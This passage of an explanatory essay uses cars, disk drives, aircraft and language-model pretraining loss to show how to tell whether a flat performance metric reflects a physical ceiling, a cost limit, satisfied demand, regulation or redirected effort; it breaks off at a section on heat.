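# Telling redirected engineering effort apart from a true performance ceiling

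## What a flat performance curve can mean

Engineers, investors and forecasters often follow a technology through its headline metric, the single number by which outsiders judge it, such as the top speed of aircraft or the clock speed of processors. Headline metrics tend to rise for years or decades and then go flat. A chart of the metric over time shows when improvement stopped, but not why. The metric may have become impossible to improve, or so expensive to improve that hardly anyone would pay. Or the engineers may have moved to other work, in which case the metric could start rising again once they return.

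The usual model of a maturing technology is the S-curve, in which performance improves slowly, then quickly, then slowly again as the technology nears its limits. Richard Foster, a management consultant, proposed it around 1970. As Asthana explained in *Jumping the technology s-curve* (1995), Foster's curve tracks progress against research and development effort, and time can stand in for effort only while R&D stays constant. Reading a limit off a chart of performance over time therefore assumes that about the same effort went into each year. The lecturer in a course on MIT OpenCourseWare also plots the curve against effort, and tells students that it is "not a magic forecasting tool".

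### Five causes of a plateau

At least five different things can flatten a curve.

- A performance ceiling is a level that more effort cannot pass with the given technology, because of physics or another hard limit. The MIT lecturer's examples include sailing ships, which depend on the power of the wind, and copper wire, which can carry only so much signal.
- A cost limit is a level that engineers can pass, but only at a price that almost no user will pay. Concorde carried passengers at twice the speed of sound from 1976 to 2003, at fares that kept nearly everyone else on slower aircraft.
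- Demand can run out first. The compact disc stores 44,100 samples of sound a second, enough to reproduce every pitch that people can hear, and few listeners have paid for more. This is satisfied demand.
- Regulation can stop a metric by law. Shoppers used to compare vacuum cleaners by motor power until the European Union capped it, at 900 watts from 2017.
- Redirected effort is money, talent or computing power that has moved from the headline metric to another goal, while engineers could still have improved the metric at a bearable cost. Apple kept the iPhone's main camera at 12 megapixels from 2015 to 2021 and worked on sensors and image processing instead, while rival phones passed 100 megapixels.

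The camera case also shows why a product can improve while a metric stays flat. On a sensor of a given size, more pixels means smaller pixels, and each one collects less light. At any date, the best combinations of qualities that the technology allows form a trade-off frontier. A phone maker can pick a different point on that frontier, or push the frontier outward toward better low-light pictures, and the megapixel count will not reflect either change.

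In real cases, several causes usually act at once. Concorde was expensive to fly, but the United States had also banned civil supersonic flight over land in 1973, which ruled out many of the routes that might have covered its costs. Computer chips are another mixed case. *Toward a new AI winter?* (2026), a paper on boom and bust in technology, notes that the typical power, frequency and single-thread performance of processors (the speed at which a chip runs one sequence of instructions) have all levelled off or slowed sharply, while the number of transistors kept growing because chips gained more cores. The extra cores look like redirected effort, but the levelling of power suggests that heat also contributed to the slowdown.

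### Two technologies with the same curve

An invented example shows how little a reader can conclude from a time chart. Two technologies, Alder and Birch, start at 40 points on the same headline metric and perform identically in every later year. The table counts effort in engineer-years, the work of one engineer for one year.

| Year | Performance of both | Alder: effort in the year | Alder: points gained per engineer-year | Birch: effort in the year | Birch: points gained per engineer-year |
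| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 60 | 100 | 0.20 | 100 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 75 | 100 | 0.15 | 75 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 80 | 100 | 0.05 | 25 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 80 | 100 | 0 | 0 | nothing to measure |
| 5 | 80 | 100 | 0 | 0 | nothing to measure |

Alder's owners kept 100 engineers working on it throughout. Each engineer-year added a fifth of a point in year 1, a twentieth in year 3, and nothing from year 4 on. Birch's owners moved their engineers to another product, a quarter of them in year 2 and the last of them by year 4. Each engineer-year of work on Birch added the same fifth of a point. Birch's curve flattened gradually before the plateau because its staff shrank, although the shape looks much like that of a technology approaching its limit.

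The two charts no longer look alike when the horizontal axis shows cumulative effort instead of years. Alder's curve reaches 80 points at 300 engineer-years and then stays flat to 500. Birch's is a straight line that reaches 80 points at 200 engineer-years and ends there, because years 4 and 5 added no effort.

The gain per engineer-year in the table is the marginal return, the improvement from the next unit of money, labour or computing power. Its reciprocal is the marginal cost, the amount needed for the next unit of improvement. Birch's marginal cost stayed at 5 engineer-years a point for as long as anyone worked on it. Alder's rose from 5 to 20, and after that no amount of work produced another point. If Alder had instead gained half a point a year from year 4, its marginal cost would have been 200 engineer-years a point. The time chart would have looked nearly as flat, but the diagnosis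 would have been a cost limit, because someone with enough money or need could still have continued.

Birch's line on the effort chart stops at 80 points, so the chart can't rule out a ceiling at 81. The managers may have moved the engineers because they expected that ceiling, in which case the drop in effort is a result of the ceiling, not evidence against it. Satisfied demand and regulation can also produce a chart like Birch's, because in both cases effort falls while the technology could still improve. Both are common reasons for redirecting effort, so the categories partly overlap. To separate them, one has to find out where the engineers went and whether anyone was willing and allowed to buy performance above 80 points.

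Some researchers think effort matters much less than this example implies. *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016) presents a model in which inventors make new designs by combining existing ideas. It attributes a field's rate of improvement at least partly, and possibly largely, to technical features such as how a design's components interact, and gives investment and engineering talent a smaller role. The paper lists as an empirical finding that the level of effort in a field is not important to its rate of progress. If that is right, a plateau is more likely to have a technical cause than the Birch story suggests. But the finding is about why some fields improve faster than others over long periods when people are working on all of them. It is hard to extend to a field that engineers have left, because the model depends on inventors to combine ideas. A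 safer conclusion is that a moderate fall in effort may not be enough to explain a complete halt in improvement.

### What hangs on the answer

Suppose the owners of both technologies put 100 engineers back to work in year 6. Alder stays at 80, while Birch goes to 100 if its line stays straight. Renewed effort fails at a true performance ceiling but succeeds where effort had only been redirected. Someone who mistakes a ceiling for redirected effort will therefore waste a great deal of money, and someone who makes the opposite mistake will be surprised by later progress. If the cause was a cost limit, renewed effort improves performance, but few customers buy the result. If demand was satisfied, the metric stays flat until somebody finds a use for more of it. If a regulation was the cause, further progress depends on the regulator.

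Waiting for year 6 is the surest way to find out, but often the answer is needed sooner. Three tests can help.

- Find an unconstrained actor, someone who pursues the metric without the particular constraint that binds ordinary producers (an air force does not have to sell tickets), and see whether that actor kept improving it.
- Work out how the marginal cost behaved as the plateau approached, since a steep climb points to a ceiling or a cost limit and a steady cost points to one of the other causes.
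- Look for a time when incentives changed and the metric became worth improving again, and see whether effort came back and what it achieved.

None of them is conclusive alone. An actor free of one constraint still has others, such as a budget. Costs can climb steeply and then fall when someone invents a better method. Progress that resumes after a long pause may come from a new technology, leaving the old one's ceiling unchanged. Clayton Christensen also found, in his study of disk drives, that firms using the same components reached plateaus at different levels of performance.

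### Terms for the AI case

A curve of this kind recently appeared in work on large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents. One of OpenAI's central measures improved slowly from 2022 to early 2026. It then improved about seven times faster, according to *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026).

A language model contains billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. In pretraining, the first stage of training, the model learns to predict text from a very large collection, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. After each batch of text, the training program adjusts the parameters to make the right tokens a little more probable. The result of this stage is the base model. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, describes the process as training a compressor or,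 equivalently, a predictor, since a good predictor can give short codes to likely text and so store the same text in less space. Pachocki thinks that most other techniques in modern AI only harness the intelligence that pretraining creates, which explains why he would want to track it with a single number.

A base model continues text, which is not enough to make it a dependable assistant, so developers add later training stages, together called post-training. The most important stage here is reinforcement learning (RL), which rewards the model for good answers or completed tasks. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, credits RL with teaching models to solve science problems, write code and behave as helpful and honest assistants.

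Pretraining may be a case of redirected effort. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the field, found that improvements in AI capabilities increasingly come from post-training, but that more computing power in the initial training continued to help. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) says that pretraining was working all along but was boring, and that reinforcement learning (RL) had most of the attention. Attention is a poor measure of effort, though. People can talk mostly about RL while most of the computing power goes elsewhere, so only figures for spending, staff or computing power could show that effort really moved.

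The headline metric for pretraining is the pretraining loss, also known as log-perplexity: the average penalty that a base model incurs when it predicts text it has not seen. Lower is better. Raschka explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". One gives the model the first three words and looks up the probability it assigned to the fourth; if that was 25%, the penalty is the negative natural logarithm of 0.25, or about 1.39. At 50% the penalty would have been 0.69, and at 100% zero. The loss is the average of these penalties over all *n* tokens in the test text:

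$$L = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln p_i$$

where *p* is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Perplexity itself is the exponential of the loss. A loss of 1.39 corresponds to a perplexity of 4, which means that the model is on average as unsure as if it had to choose among four equally likely tokens.

In principle, this metric has a performance ceiling, which is a floor on the loss because lower is better. Suppose half of all people who write "I really like" continue with "chocolate" and the other half with "coffee". The best possible model gives each word 50% and still has an average penalty of 0.69, because the writers themselves vary. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) states the general rule that the minimum loss is the conditional entropy of the text, the uncertainty about the next token that remains even for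 someone who knows the true probabilities. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) proves that more parameters and training data do not move this floor. But nobody knows exactly where the floor is for real text, so a flat loss curve could be close to it or still far above it.

The loss does not depend on RL, as Kaplan notes, so a company could spend heavily on RL and greatly improve its products while the loss curve stayed flat. The loss is also hard to compare between model families. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) lists different training data and different tokenizers, the programs that cut text into tokens, among the reasons. A tokenizer that makes longer tokens gives the model more to guess at each step, so the loss per token goes up even if the model knows just as much.

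The most obvious measure for the effort axis is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). *Predict before you train* (2026) applies the standard approximation of six FLOP per parameter per training token to models for particle physics. By the same approximation, a model with 100 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens of text would take about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. OpenAI plotted its losses against dates, and Raschka wrote that he would still love to see them plotted against training FLOP. That plot would be much closer to the chart that separates Alder from Birch, but it would leave out researchers' work on compute efficiency, which means finding methods that need less training compute to reach a given level of performance. Two companies could use the same FLOP on each new model and get quite different curves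 because one kept its best researchers on pretraining and the other moved them to RL.

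## Setting up the comparison: the metric, the effort and the expected results

Preparing for the three tests means fixing the metric, finding a measure of effort, comparing producers with one another, looking for another quality that began improving faster when the metric stopped improving, and writing down beforehand what each result would imply. The fuel economy of American cars is a good practice case because the figures go back fifty years and the plateau has already ended.

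### Fixing the metric

The US Environmental Protection Agency has collected data on every new model of car and light truck since 1975. EPA (2026), the latest edition of its Automotive Trends Report, shows that new vehicles averaged 13.1 miles per gallon in the 1975 model year and 22.0 in 1987. The average fell to 19.3 by 2004, then rose to 27.2 by 2024, or 25.6 without electric cars and plug-in hybrids. An observer in 2004, after seventeen years without improvement, could easily have concluded that the gasoline car was close to its limit.

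The best cars of each year had a different history from the average.

| Model year | Average new vehicle (mpg) | Best gasoline car, hybrids excluded (mpg) | Best vehicle of any kind (mpg) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1975 | 13.1 | 28.3 | 28.3 |
| 1980 | 19.2 | 36.1 | 40.3 (diesel) |
| 1985 | 21.3 | 49.6 | 49.6 |
| 1990 | 21.2 | 53.4 | 53.4 |
| 1995 | 20.5 | 47.3 | 47.3 |
| 2000 | 19.8 | 39.4 | 57.4 (hybrid) |
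| 2005 | 19.9 | 35.1 | 53.3 (hybrid) |
| 2010 | 22.6 | 36.8 | 60.2 (fuel cell) |
| 2015 | 24.6 | 39.5 | 121.3 (electric) |
| 2024 | 27.2 | 41.6 | 137.0 (electric) |

A record is better evidence of what engineers can build than an average, which reflects what companies sell. In 1990 the best gasoline car, the tiny GM Metro, went two and a half times as far on a gallon as the average vehicle, so the average vehicle was far from the limit of gasoline technology. It could still have been near the limit for a car of its size and power, and only a comparison of similar cars can settle that.

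The gasoline record then fell by a third between 1990 and 2005. A ceiling can stop a record from rising, but it gives no reason for one to fall. A lack of buyers does, and stricter safety and emission rules might. (Some of the fall is an artefact, since EPA notes that its figures for very efficient older cars are higher than its present methods would give.)

Records can also come from machines too unusual for practical use. In 2005 the PAC-Car II, a one-person prototype built by students at ETH Zurich, covered the equivalent of 5,385 kilometres on a litre of gasoline, but that record is not a sensible basis for setting a target for family cars.

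Averages also move when the mix of products changes. Sedans and station wagons made up 70% of new vehicles in 1990 and 51% in 2005, as buyers switched to sport utility vehicles. If each type of vehicle had kept its 1990 fuel economy while the mix changed to that of 2005, the average would have been 19.8 mpg according to EPA's figures by type, almost the same as the actual 19.9. The change in mix therefore accounts for the whole decline after 1990, but it doesn't explain why fuel economy within each type barely changed. Sedans and wagons, for instance, went from 23.3 mpg to 23.5 in fifteen years.

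Finally, the metric has to belong to one technology. EPA converts the electricity that an electric car uses into gallons of gasoline with the same energy, so one chart can cover both gasoline and electric cars, but it hides the change of technology. The last column of the table shows fuel economy more than doubling since 1990, while the column for gasoline cars has never returned to its 1990 level. Which column to use depends on whether the question is about the limits of the gasoline engine or of cars in general, and the analyst should choose before looking at the data.

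### Finding a measure of effort

The ideal measure of effort would be the hours, money or computing power that producers spent on improving the metric. Car companies publish their total research budgets but rarely divide them by purpose. Even with a full breakdown, some work would be hard to assign to one purpose, because a better valve can save fuel or add power, and the engineer who designs it doesn't have to decide which.

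One alternative is to track the results of engineering work at a lower level than the headline metric. For gasoline engines, these results clearly show that engineers kept working. EPA tracks specific power, which is horsepower per cubic inch of cylinder volume. It has risen steadily by about 0.02 every year since 1975 and has more than doubled. *Automobiles on Steroids* (Knittel, 2011) also describes the spread of new parts. Fuel injection replaced carburettors, most engines came to have more than two valves per cylinder, and by 2006 nearly 70% of vehicles had a transmission with at least five speeds.

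In the invented Birch example, the owners moved the technology's staff to another product, but the car engineers stayed where they were. If an analyst had plotted fuel economy against total engineering effort, the chart would have shown steady effort and no gain, like Alder's, and the analyst would have concluded that fuel economy had reached a ceiling. The measure has to count effort aimed at the metric, because a total for the whole product can hide a shift to other goals.

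Incentives can be a rough guide to what engineers were aiming for. In the United States, Corporate Average Fuel Economy (CAFE) standards set a minimum average fuel economy for each manufacturer's new vehicles. The standard for cars rose from 18 mpg in 1978, the first model year covered, to 27.5 in 1985. According to Knittel, it did not rise between 1990 and the time of his study, and the standard for light trucks rose by only 10%. Real gasoline prices fell by 30% between 1980 and 2004. Manufacturers therefore had much less reason to pursue fuel economy in 1995 than in 1982. That makes redirected effort plausible, but incentives don't measure effort, and fuel economy could have reached a ceiling in the same years by coincidence.

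### Comparing producers

If the technology causes a plateau, every firm that uses it should plateau at about the same level. Christensen compared firms this way in his study of disk drives, published as two papers in 1992.

A disk drive stores data as small magnetic regions on a spinning disk, and a head reads and writes them. The usual metric for heads and disks is recording density, the number of bits per square inch. Manufacturers originally made the core of the head from ferrite, a magnetic ceramic, and coated the disks with particles of iron oxide. To reach higher densities, they had to shape the ferrite more finely and make the coating thinner and smoother, and many expected both to become impossible eventually. Manufacturers replaced both materials with thin metal films, which they deposited by methods similar to those used to make chips. IBM introduced thin-film heads in its 3370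 drive in 1979, but other manufacturers kept selling drives with ferrite heads well into the 1980s.

Christensen found in *Exploring the Limits of the Technology S-Curve. Part I* (1992) that individual components like these improved along S-curves, but the flattening was specific to the firm. Some firms got far more performance out of the existing components than others, so the plateau at which a firm gave up on a component was not the component's limit.

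Suppose firm A stops at 10 million bits per square inch, announces that ferrite is exhausted and moves to thin film, while firm B continues to 25 million with the same kind of head. The ceiling for ferrite is then at least 25 million, so A stopped well below it. The best producer's result gives a lower bound on the ceiling, but the comparison gives no upper bound. If B then stops at 25 million, it may have reached the ceiling, or it may have come to believe, as A did, that ferrite was exhausted.

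Christensen wrote that an old technology may fail to progress because people forecast that it is maturing, rather than the forecast being a response to the lack of progress. Managers who expect the curve to flatten move their engineers to other work, which flattens the curve. He also found that firms that switched early to new components gained no strategic advantage over firms that concentrated on extending the old ones. If the old components had already reached their limit when the early firms switched, one would expect the firms that stayed with them to have fallen behind.

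The evidence has weak points. Two firms that both use "ferrite heads" may not have equivalent hardware, since one may have a better supplier or better electronics for reading a faint signal. If the firm that got furthest paid much more for each gain, its success is compatible with a cost limit. And when there are only a few producers, as with the leading AI labs, most of the evidence comes from one exceptional firm.

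Car companies are a recent example of the first problem. Between 2019 and 2024, nearly all the large manufacturers in the American market raised their average fuel economy. When EPA leaves out electric cars and plug-in hybrids, seven of them show declines instead, while Toyota still shows a large increase. This is good evidence that the seven could have done better with vehicles that take all their energy from gasoline, but poor evidence about the gasoline engine alone, because part of Toyota's gain came from selling more hybrids, which recover energy in braking and let the engine run more efficiently.

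Christensen's other paper, *Exploring the Limits of the Technology S-Curve. Part II* (1992), is about architecture, meaning the way the parts of a product fit together. He found that new firms had an advantage over established ones in new architectures but not in components. The standard example is the first 8-inch drives, which looked like a step backwards on a chart of capacity because they held much less than the 14-inch drives in mainframe computers. Makers of minicomputers bought them anyway because they were small. A chart of capacity alone could not show that improvement, which is a good reason to look at other qualities before deciding that a technology has stopped improving.

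### Looking for a quality that sped up

American cars had such a quality. The average new vehicle had 104 horsepower in 1980 and 209 in 2005. EPA's estimate of the time to reach 60 miles per hour fell from 15.6 seconds to 9.0. Average weight rose from 3,228 pounds to 4,059. Heavier and more powerful cars generally burn more fuel, so keeping fuel economy flat in these years required better technology.

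The trade-off frontier makes this idea measurable. A manufacturer that gives up fuel economy for power or weight moves along the frontier, while technology that delivers the same power and weight with less fuel, at the same cost, shifts it. If fuel economy plateaus and the frontier stays still, that is a sign of a ceiling or a cost limit. If fuel economy plateaus while the frontier keeps shifting, manufacturers have been using their progress for something else, such as power or weight.

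Knittel estimated the frontier from nearly all the cars and light trucks on sale in the United States from 1980 to 2006, with more than 14,000 observations for cars and 12,000 for trucks. His basic equation is

$$\ln(\text{mpg}) = T_{\text{year}} + \beta_1\ln(\text{weight}) + \beta_2\ln(\text{horsepower}) + \beta_3\ln(\text{torque}) + \text{other features} + \varepsilon$$

In this equation, a car's fuel economy depends on its weight, its horsepower, its torque (the turning force of the engine), a few features such as a diesel engine or a manual gearbox, and the year. The error term ε covers everything else. Because the equation uses logarithms, its coefficients can be read roughly as percentage changes in fuel economy. In the version that Knittel relies on for cars, 10% less weight goes with about 4.2% better fuel economy, and 10% less horsepower with about 2.6%. Torque makes little difference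 once the equation includes horsepower.

The term of interest is T, which measures, for each year, how much further a car goes on a gallon than a 1980 car with the same weight, power and features. By 2006 it had reached 0.511 for cars. Knittel's averages for the cars on offer in 1980 and 2006 show roughly how carmakers used that progress.

| Change in the average car, 1980 to 2006 | Effect on the logarithm of mpg |
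| --- | --- |
| Better technology at the same weight and power | +0.511 |
| Weight from 3,042 to 3,455 pounds | −0.053 |
| Horsepower from 111 to 247 | −0.210 |
| Torque from 226 to 330 pound-feet | −0.017 |
| Fewer diesels, and less advantage from manual gearboxes | −0.050 |
| Sum | +0.18 |

A change of 0.18 in the logarithm is an improvement of about 20%. The average car on offer went from 22.9 to 27.1 mpg, or 18%, so the equation accounts for the outcome quite well. Extra horsepower alone offset two-fifths of the progress.

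Knittel concludes that fuel economy could have increased by nearly 60% from 1980 to 2006 if weight, horsepower and torque had stayed at their 1980 levels. It actually increased by 15%. The 60% figure looks slightly low, because his lowest estimate of T for cars, 0.485, converts to 62%, not the 58% he gives. The 2009 working-paper version of *Automobiles on Steroids* has "nearly 50 percent" instead, so both figures circulate. The actual increase depends on the metric. It's 18% for the average car on offer but, by EPA's estimates, only 5% for the average vehicle sold, because that average includes the move from cars to trucks. On any of these measures, most of the possible gain in fuel economy went into something else.

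The frontier didn't shift at a constant rate, though. T for cars rose by about 3.6 points a year up to 1986 and by about 1.5 points a year after that. Knittel found that progress was fastest when gasoline was expensive and the standards were rising, with correlations of 0.71 and 0.64 for cars. Manufacturers may have put more work into efficiency when it was more profitable, as other economists have found for air conditioners, or they may have made the easy improvements first. These explanations are hard to tell apart with 26 annual observations and two incentives that faded in the 1980s, and Knittel warns against reading too much into the result.

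### What happened after the standards rose

Incentives changed again in the 2000s. Gasoline prices rose by more than 70% between 2004 and 2008, the Bush administration adopted higher standards in 2007, and the Obama administration then required 35.5 mpg by 2016. (That figure comes from the older laboratory tests used for compliance, which give higher numbers than EPA's estimates for real driving.) The average new vehicle went from 19.3 mpg in 2004 to 24.7 in 2016 and 27.2 in 2024. Fuel economy rose by 41% from 2004 to 2024, while horsepower still grew by 23% and weight by 6%.

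In one of his published projections for 2016, Knittel expected fuel economy on the compliance tests to rise 20%, from 25.8 to 30.9 mpg, if technology kept improving at its average rate and weight, power and the mix of cars and trucks stayed at their 2006 levels. This projection makes a fair test because the real vehicles came close to meeting those conditions. From 2005 to 2016, average weight barely changed, the truck share stayed at about 45%, and horsepower rose by 10%. EPA's average fuel economy rose 23%, from 20.1 mpg in 2006 to 24.7 in 2016.

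So once manufacturers largely stopped making vehicles heavier and faster, the progress appeared as better fuel economy, at about the rate the frontier implied. This is much better evidence for redirected effort than the fitted equation alone was in 2011. It does not confirm every part of the 60% estimate, because the average car never returned to its 1980 weight and power.

### Whether the qualities can be traded freely

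Using a fitted frontier requires assuming that a manufacturer can trade horsepower for fuel economy at the rate the equation implies. But the equation comes from comparing different cars, and those with 10% less horsepower may get better mileage partly because their designers also saved fuel in other ways, such as choosing narrow tires or a sleeker body. In that case, fitting a smaller engine to an existing car would improve its mileage by less than the predicted 2.6%. Knittel writes that if the trade-offs are only correlations, his calculations describe what would happen if buyers chose differently among the vehicles already on sale, not what would happen if manufacturers redesigned them.

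Some technologies also favour one quality over another. Extra valves let an engine take in more air at high speed, which helps acceleration more than fuel economy. Knittel's main equation doesn't allow for this, because in it technology improves every car's fuel economy by the same factor. He tried two alternatives without this assumption. In one, he estimated the trade-offs from the cars of 1980 to 1982, used them to predict the fuel economy of later cars, and counted the difference between the actual and predicted figures as progress. In the other, he matched each later car with the four most similar cars of 1980. The results for cars by 2006 range widely, from 53% to 86%, but even the lowest is far above the actual increase in fuel economy.

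Cost is harder to account for, because the frontier is supposed to connect cars that cost the same to build, and Knittel had no data on what manufacturers spent. When he used prices as a stand-in, his estimate of T fell only from 0.511 to 0.483 or 0.500, depending on how he entered them. But a car's price depends on its leather seats and brand as well as its engine. If saving fuel cost manufacturers more than adding power did, part of the gap between 60% and 15% came from a cost limit.

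The equation also omits other qualities, such as crash protection, which adds weight that a manufacturer can't just remove to get back to 1980 because the law requires much of that protection. Independent estimates also differ. Knittel cites a 2005 study by Nicholas Lutsey and Daniel Sperling, who calculated that fuel economy would have been 12% higher in 2004 if weight, size and acceleration had stayed at their 1987 levels. His own results imply about 22% for the same years. He thinks their figure is too low because they had to use imprecise measures of engine efficiency and drag.

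None of these objections comes close to making a performance ceiling a plausible explanation for American fuel economy, but they do give the 60% estimate a wide margin of error. They matter more for technologies that have no later period like 2006 to 2016, because the fitted frontier is then the only evidence. In those cases, an analyst should check what was achieved by actual products that made the trade, such as a current model with an old-fashioned engine size.

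### Writing down what each result would imply

After the fact, an analyst can make almost any result fit almost any diagnosis. If fuel economy had stayed flat after 2007, someone could have blamed the ceiling, weak standards or too little time for the engineers. Writing down the expected results beforehand leaves the analyst less room to do this.

American cars offer a chance to try this comparison now, because the incentive has just reversed. In February 2026 EPA eliminated its greenhouse gas standards for vehicles. In September the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which runs the CAFE programme, signed a final rule, *The Safer Affordable Fuel-Efficient (SAFE) Vehicles Rule III* (2026), that resets the standards for model years 2022 to 2031. The agency argues that the earlier rules pushed manufacturers into designs that did not match market demand. Regulators expect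 the new rules to result in an average of 34.9 mpg by 2031, down from an earlier projection of 50.4, according to CBS News' *Trump administration rolls back Biden-era fuel economy standards* (2026).

Suppose the fuel economy of gasoline vehicles levels off over the next few years. If manufacturers have redirected their effort, horsepower or weight should rise faster within each type of vehicle, and a new estimate of T should keep increasing. If gasoline technology has reached a ceiling, T should stop increasing, and fuel economy should stay flat even in models whose weight and power don't change. If cost is the limit, a few expensive models should keep improving while the rest do not. The prediction should also specify how long to wait. EPA puts a vehicle's redesign cycle at about five years, so two flat years after a change in the rules would be very weak evidence for any of these explanations.

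An analyst should also name the unconstrained actors before finding out how far they got, since it's always possible to find one who succeeded or one who failed. The analyst should define "progress resumed" with a number, such as at least half the rate of improvement before the plateau, and set a range of dates and a definition of effort for the cost test. The analyst should also decide in advance what to do if the tests disagree. This will often mean reporting a mixed verdict that attributes part of the slowdown to a cost limit and part to redirected effort.

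The table gives the expected results for the three tests, assuming that the actor, the costs and the later progress all concern the same technology.

| Test | Performance ceiling | Cost limit | Redirected effort | Ambiguous results |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Did an unconstrained actor keep improving the metric? | No. Even actors with large budgets and a strong need stop at about the same level. | Yes, but at a price that ordinary users would refuse. | Yes, at a cost that ordinary producers could have borne. | The actor stopped, but had another constraint or no longer needed the improvement. Or the actor continued with a different technology. |
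| How did the marginal cost behave near the plateau? | It rises without limit, until more effort brings no gain at all. | It rises steeply but stays finite, and passes what users will pay. | It stays steady or rises slowly until the effort leaves. | Nobody worked on the metric near the plateau, so there is no cost to observe. Or the effort figures mix several goals. |
| When incentives changed, did effort return, and what did it achieve? | Effort returns and the metric stays where it was. | The metric improves while someone pays the high price, and stops when the money does. | The metric improves again at roughly the old cost. | Effort never returned, or returned only briefly. Or progress resumed because of a new invention, which may have removed an old ceiling. |

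## Whether unconstrained actors kept going: military aircraft speed

The Boeing 707 entered service in 1958 and cruised at a little over 80% of the speed of sound. The Boeing 787, introduced in 2011, cruises at 85%. Airlines have to sell seats at prices passengers will pay, and that alone could explain why nearly all of them stayed at this speed. Air forces and research agencies don't have this constraint. If their aircraft kept getting faster after airliners stopped, the airliners' plateau was not a physical ceiling on aircraft speed.

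Engineers state these speeds as Mach numbers, which are multiples of the local speed of sound. Above about 36,000 feet, Mach 1 is roughly 660 miles per hour.

### Records and research flights

The table combines official speed records for jets with notable flights by three rocket-powered research aircraft and one bomber.

| Date | Aircraft | Type | Speed (mph) | Mach number |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
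| August 1947 | Douglas Skystreak | Research jet, official record | 651 | 0.8 |
| November 1947 | Bell X-1 | Research rocket plane | 891 | 1.35 |
| August 1955 | F-100C | Fighter, official record | 822 | 1.25 |
| March 1956 | Fairey Delta 2 | Research jet, official record | 1,132 | 1.7 |
| September 1956 | Bell X-2 | Research rocket plane | 2,094 | 3.2 |
| May 1958 | YF-104A | Fighter prototype, official record | 1,404 | 2.1 |
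| November 1961 | F4H-1F Phantom II | Fighter, official record | 1,606 | 2.4 |
| July 1962 | Ye-166 | Soviet prototype, official record | 1,666 | 2.5 |
| May 1965 | YF-12A | Interceptor prototype, official record | 2,070 | 3.1 |
| April 1966 | XB-70 | Bomber prototype | 2,020 | 3.1 |
| October 1967 | X-15 | Research rocket plane | 4,519 | 6.7 |
| July 1976 | SR-71 | Reconnaissance jet, official record | 2,193 | 3.3 |

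The official airspeed record more than tripled in 29 years, and about half of the gain came after the 707 entered service, so there was no ceiling at Mach 0.85.

These flights are stronger evidence the more closely the aircraft resembled an airliner. The X-15 is the weakest comparison because a bomber carried it up and released it, its rocket burned for only a couple of minutes, and it then glided down to a dry lake bed. For its fastest flight, engineers sprayed it with a heat-resistant coating that proved too troublesome for regular use. The SR-71 is much better evidence because it was a jet that took off from an ordinary runway, and the US Air Force flew it on missions for more than twenty years. The XB-70 most resembled an airliner. It was longer than a 707, weighed over 500,000 pounds at take-off, and reached Mach 3 on six jet engines.

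These flights rule out a performance ceiling for airliners, but not a cost limit. The XB-70 programme cost about $1.5 billion and produced two aircraft, and Lockheed built only 32 SR-71s, so an airline may not have been able to afford such an aircraft.

Official records can also lag behind what engineers have achieved. In September 1948 the official record was 671 mph, although Chuck Yeager had flown the X-1 at 891 mph ten months earlier. The flight was secret, and the X-1 was a rocket plane dropped from a bomber. Military data are useful for this test because the buyers are rich and motivated, but for the same reason the best results may stay secret for years.

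### Why fighters levelled off

Fighters have a plateau of their own. The table gives the approximate top speed of fighters in service.

| Entered service | Fighter | Top speed (Mach) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1949 | F-86 | 0.9 |
| 1954 | F-100 | 1.3 |
| 1958 | F-104 | 2.0 |
| 1961 | F-4B | 2.1 |
| 1970 | MiG-25 | 2.8 |
| 1974 | F-15 | 2.5 |
| 1979 | F-16 | 2.0 |
| 2001 | F/A-18E | 1.8 |
| 2005 | F-22 | 2.0 to 2.25 |
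| 2015 | F-35 | 1.6 |

Most fighters reach these speeds only in short dashes, without bombs or fuel tanks under the wings. *A Troubling Past* (Hallion, 1990), a history of American fighter procurement, reports that fighter speeds rose from 550 mph in 1945 to nearly 1,500 mph slightly over a decade later, and that engineers had established the basic speed and altitude of the modern fighter by the end of 1958. Later figures support this. *Trends in Air-to-Air Combat* (Stillion, 2015) gives a top speed of 1,210 knots for the F-4B, the US Navy's fastest fighter in 1963, and about 1,050 knots for the F/A-18E. *How Vietnam Era F-100 Super Sabre Failures Shaped the F-15 F-22* (Osborn, 2025) puts the F-35, the newest American fighter in service, at Mach 1.6, well below the F-104.

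This plateau was not a performance ceiling either. The YF-12A carried a radar and air-to-air missiles at Mach 3 in the 1960s, and the Soviet Union put the MiG-25 into regular service. A more ambitious American interceptor, the F-108, got as far as a full-size mockup. Its manufacturer, North American, said it would cruise and fight at Mach 3 with a radius of 1,000 nautical miles, according to the Air Force Life Cycle Management Center's *Triplesonic Interceptors*. The Air Force cancelled the F-108 in 1959 and never bought the YF-12A in quantity. One reason was that the Soviet Union was turning from bombers to ballistic missiles, which interceptors could not stop.

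The best evidence for redirected effort is a design that the Air Force rejected. In the mid-1960s, its planners designed a fighter, the F-X, that would weigh more than 60,000 pounds and reach Mach 2.7. John Boyd, a fighter pilot and engineer who had just joined the Air Staff's requirements office, rejected the design in October 1966. According to Hallion, Boyd wanted a lighter aircraft that could turn and accelerate better, and the redesigned F-X became the F-15. Two years later, Boyd and his allies worried that even the F-15 was too big and fast, and argued for a fighter with a top speed below Mach 2. The Air Staff refused to change the F-15, but the group's ideas led to the programme that produced the F-16.

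Combat results explain why Boyd found support. In Korea, American fighters had shot down about ten enemy aircraft for each loss, but over Vietnam, Air Force fighters shot down only 2.4 MiGs for each loss to MiGs. Hallion blames this partly on poor training and partly on a generation of aircraft that the Air Force had designed around speed, to intercept bombers or deliver nuclear weapons.

### What heat does to a fast aircraft

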